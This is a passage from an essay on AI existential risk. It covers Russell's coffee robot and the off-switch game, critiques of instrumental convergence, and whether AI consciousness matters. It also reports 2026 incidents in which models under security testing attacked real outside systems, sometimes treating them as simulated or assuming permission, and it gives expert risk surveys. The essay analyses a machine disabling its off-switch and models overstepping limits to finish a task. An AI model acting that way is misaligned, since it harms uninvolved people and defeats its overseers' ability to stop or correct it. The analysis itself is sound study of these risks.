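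Russell, LeCun, Zador and others argued about this online in autumn 2019. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine a goal like this without safeguards. In the example, any penalty above 0.04 for disabling the switch stops the robot from disabling it. But the penalty covers only one way to avoid being switched off. The robot could also lock the kitchen door behind it or wait until nobody is at home, and the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

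Russell prefers to make the robot unsure what people want. He and his colleagues worked out a version of this in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the coffee would benefit its owner (worth +10) and a 40% chance that it would harm them (worth −10), perhaps because of a heart condition. The owner knows which is true.

- If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
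- If it leaves the switch alone, the owner stops it in the harmful case, which then counts as 0. It can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

This robot does better by letting people switch it off. The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes and vanishes if the robot becomes certain that the coffee is good. So instrumental convergence depends on how people design the machine and isn't a law of all intelligent things.

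Whether the fear is justified also depends on what the machine can reach. A coffee robot that can't touch its own switch may have a reason to disable the switch but no way to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI in general. A very capable model that only writes text has fewer ways to act than one with access to tools and infrastructure, and a less capable system can do more damage if people give it a critical job.

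### How strong is the pull?

Bostrom drew a much bigger conclusion than Russell's example supports. He wrote in 2014 that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test whether instrumental convergence makes that likely, by considering what an agent with randomly chosen basic desires would tend to do.

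He found that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. As a simple example of the last tendency, if a corridor leads left to one room and right to nine, an agent with random tastes that wants to reach its favourite room will turn right nine times out of ten.

Gallow found no tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results only weakly support Bostrom's prediction. A tendency to keep options open might even lead a machine to leave humans alone, since it couldn't easily undo wiping us out.

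Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires are random can understate the danger. An agent with random desires might be indifferent to being switched off, or even prefer it. But companies build machines to finish tasks, and almost every task requires the machine to keep running. Companies also train their models to accept correction, which tends to reduce the danger, and the assumption leaves this out too.

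Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question a different step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals. The usual reasoning is that if engineers reprogram the coffee robot to make tea, less coffee will arrive, so the robot should resist. They reply that an agent that gives up a goal isn't neglecting any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems to conflict with Gallow's second tendency, though an agent could be inclined to keep its goals even if dropping them wouldn't be irrational. Even if the coffee robot has no reason to resist reprogramming, it can still have a reason to disable its switch.

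In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and asks whether any existing account will do. If promoting a goal only means making success more likely, too many actions count. Learning Portuguese would make a robot slightly more likely to get coffee in Lisbon, but nobody predicts that robots will converge on learning Portuguese.

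Wanting power is also very different from wanting to exterminate everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which seek power without always destroying their rivals, partly because they may care at least a little about their rivals' people. They nevertheless take instrumental convergence seriously and say researchers are still working out how strong it is.

Russell's example shows how a machine without any human instincts could still come into conflict with people, much as humans have ruined gorillas' habitat without disliking gorillas. On balance, this answers Pinker, LeCun and Zador on that narrow point. It doesn't show how likely such a conflict is, and the critics give good reasons not to treat catastrophe as the default.

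### What would consciousness add?

The coffee robot is dangerous without being conscious, although most Americans say that a conscious AI would be more dangerous. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes another of Russell's thought experiments about this. You inspect a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then somebody tells you that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this makes "absolutely no difference" to your prediction.

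Russell's example shows that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. It doesn't show that consciousness never affects what a machine does, because he fixes the program's behaviour in advance.

VanRullen imagines a magic wand, like the fairy's in *Pinocchio*, that could make an AI conscious without changing its abilities. A limited AI would become a conscious but equally limited AI, and it's hard to see how that could bring about doomsday. VanRullen puts current AI somewhere around the level of a cockroach or a mouse, which is much too low for models that can break into companies' computers. But the argument doesn't depend on that comparison, since making a dangerous AI conscious this way would leave it about as dangerous as before.

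In reality there is no such wand, and VanRullen describes several ways in which consciousness might come with other changes that do matter.

VanRullen considers an advanced AI that destroys humanity because it is conscious and people have mistreated it, much as in *R.U.R.* But suffering wouldn't be enough for revenge. The machine would also have to understand who was hurting it, want to hit back and be able to. Battery hens probably suffer a great deal without meeting all these conditions. A machine might also act out revenge without feeling anything, if it had learned from human stories that mistreated robots do this.

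Consciousness might also make androids less dangerous by enabling empathy. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without consciousness "sociopaths" and thinks it urgent to make them conscious, because a being that can't feel can't share others' feelings. At least two AI companies aim to develop artificial consciousness partly for this reason. VanRullen thinks consciousness might be necessary for empathy but doesn't guarantee it, and notes that conscious humans built nuclear weapons and caused global warming.

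Consciousness might also turn out to be necessary for some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning. Companies that wanted to build very capable machines would then have to build conscious ones, perhaps without meaning to. The most dangerous machines would all be conscious, but the danger would come from their abilities.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes building AI that we can be confident is not conscious. His extreme example is a giant lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer and has almost no inner workings for a theory of consciousness to apply to. Hoel argues that an AI with good reason to believe it wasn't conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down, whereas one that believed it was conscious might agree with some utilitarians that its welfare outweighs ours, and kill everyone on moral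 grounds. He describes that outcome as a success of alignment (the effort to give AI good values), because the AI would be following its ethics correctly.

Hoel's argument is mostly about what an AI believes, so an AI that wrongly believed it was conscious would pose the same problem. The argument also has little bearing on the coffee robot, which never considers its own welfare. Hoel accepts that an unconscious AI could still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons or learn to deceive people. Researchers could test part of the idea by training two copies of a model, one to believe it has experiences and the other to believe it has none, and comparing how often each resists shutdown.

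Graziano hopes that feelings would restrain machines, while Hoel hopes that a lack of feelings would. Neither hope is absurd, but nobody has good evidence for either. Both depend on the machine's goals and abilities, which matter whether or not it is conscious.

### What AI models did in 2026

In 2026, several AI models entered real outside systems during security tests. These incidents are closer to a machine escaping human control than anything in the thought experiments. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents involving its own models.

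In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes LeCun as saying that until someone has a hint of a design for intelligent autonomous systems, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". That was a fair reason to put off the argument in 2019, but it no longer is.

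Anthropic found two main faults in the models: biased reasoning and recklessness, which led them to keep trying to complete the task even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger evidence, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but mostly carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable.

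Of the other models, one stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although in most replays it kept going. Another identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models, and no goals beyond the task in these four cases. In some cases, the models tried to stop the exercise.

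The models look more like Russell's coffee robot than the uprising scenario, in that they did harm because it helped them finish a job. They had no bodies, didn't act as a group and didn't revolt, since they were pursuing the goal that people had given them. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them went as far as Russell's robot by trying to stop people from switching it off.

LeCun and Zador can point out that none of the models showed any urge to dominate. But their assurance that AI will serve whatever goals we set looks less comforting, because these models did serve the goal they were set, and that harmed strangers.

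Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has already changed its mind once. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, but by September it had decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad, and it agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI, investigate independently. The September assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

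Anthropic also simulated the most serious case to see whether newer models would do better. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer ones. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would have done in a real one.

### What AI researchers expect

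In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 were asked to estimate the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but the average was much higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very large numbers. Kestin and Soares compared these figures with the estimates of their Harvard audience.

The organizers invited about 20,000 researchers, and only around one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the methods and says misunderstandings have led people to underrate them. It describes a 2024 round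 as finished, with results "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, made by a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which would be far short of extinction but worse than any war in history. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

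| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts therefore thought the risk by 2100 would be about five times higher in a world where machines match or surpass us. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason other than pride to fear being surpassed.

The public was less worried than the experts about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave this a 35% chance, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The forecasters mostly expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, which have little in common with a robot uprising.

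A newer survey suggests that many AI researchers are worried. More than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

These numbers are judgments, not measurements. Election forecasters can learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction. A median of 5% or 10% shows that many informed people don't dismiss the danger, but most of them expect humanity to survive it.

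### If pride causes the fear, is the fear wrong?

Even if psychologists proved that people fear an android uprising because they hate the thought of humanity losing its rank, the fear could still be justified. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A belief can come from a bad source and still be true. If a man wakes from a nightmare convinced that his house is on fire, the nightmare is a poor reason to believe it, but if he goes downstairs and smells smoke, he has a good one. Freud, who readily explained beliefs by hidden motives, accepted this. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief that comes from a wish, and added that it could still be true. His example was a girl who dreams that a prince will marry her, which occasionally happens.

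A belief's origin does weaken it when the person would have believed it whether or not it was true and has no other evidence. Other people shouldn't act on such a belief alone.

If you think there is a 5% chance of a machine revolt and then learn that your neighbour expects one, how much you should change your estimate depends on how much more likely she would be to expect a revolt if one were coming than if it weren't. If hurt pride would make her expect one either way, her fear isn't evidence and you should stay at 5%. If she were twice as likely to expect a revolt when one was coming as when it wasn't, your odds would rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a chance of about 9.5%.

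Most people who answer polls about AI have never studied the question, so their answers probably aren't based on evidence of danger. The polls are not strong evidence themselves, and they would be weaker still if pride explained the answers. Pride wouldn't weaken Russell's argument, because anyone can check his reasoning without knowing how he feels about being surpassed.

Human pride might also explain why people imagine a proud army of androids that wants our place at the top, and that could discredit this version of the fear. But neither pride nor any other fact about human psychology would explain why a model carried on with an attack during a security test, so pride wouldn't discredit a fear based on that behavior.

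The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger. Turing suspected that pride made people deny that machines could ever think. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy looks for the root causes of doubts about AI risk. Money is an obvious candidate, because a company that sells AI has good reason to call it safe. LeCun was working for Facebook when he and Zador told people not to fear the Terminator.

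But LeCun's salary doesn't make the comparison with horns any worse. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. People who warn about AI could be dismissed in the same way. Russell and Soares have sold books about the danger, safety organizations raise money because of it, and a quarter of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing. If motives like these were enough to refute a view, they would refute the views on both sides.

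Motives matter more when we can't check a claim ourselves. Jacob Coxon gave up his job to warn about AI, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Anthropic says it searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse, but outsiders can't repeat the search, and the company would prefer that answer. Letting METR read the transcripts helps, because METR has much less to lose from bad news.
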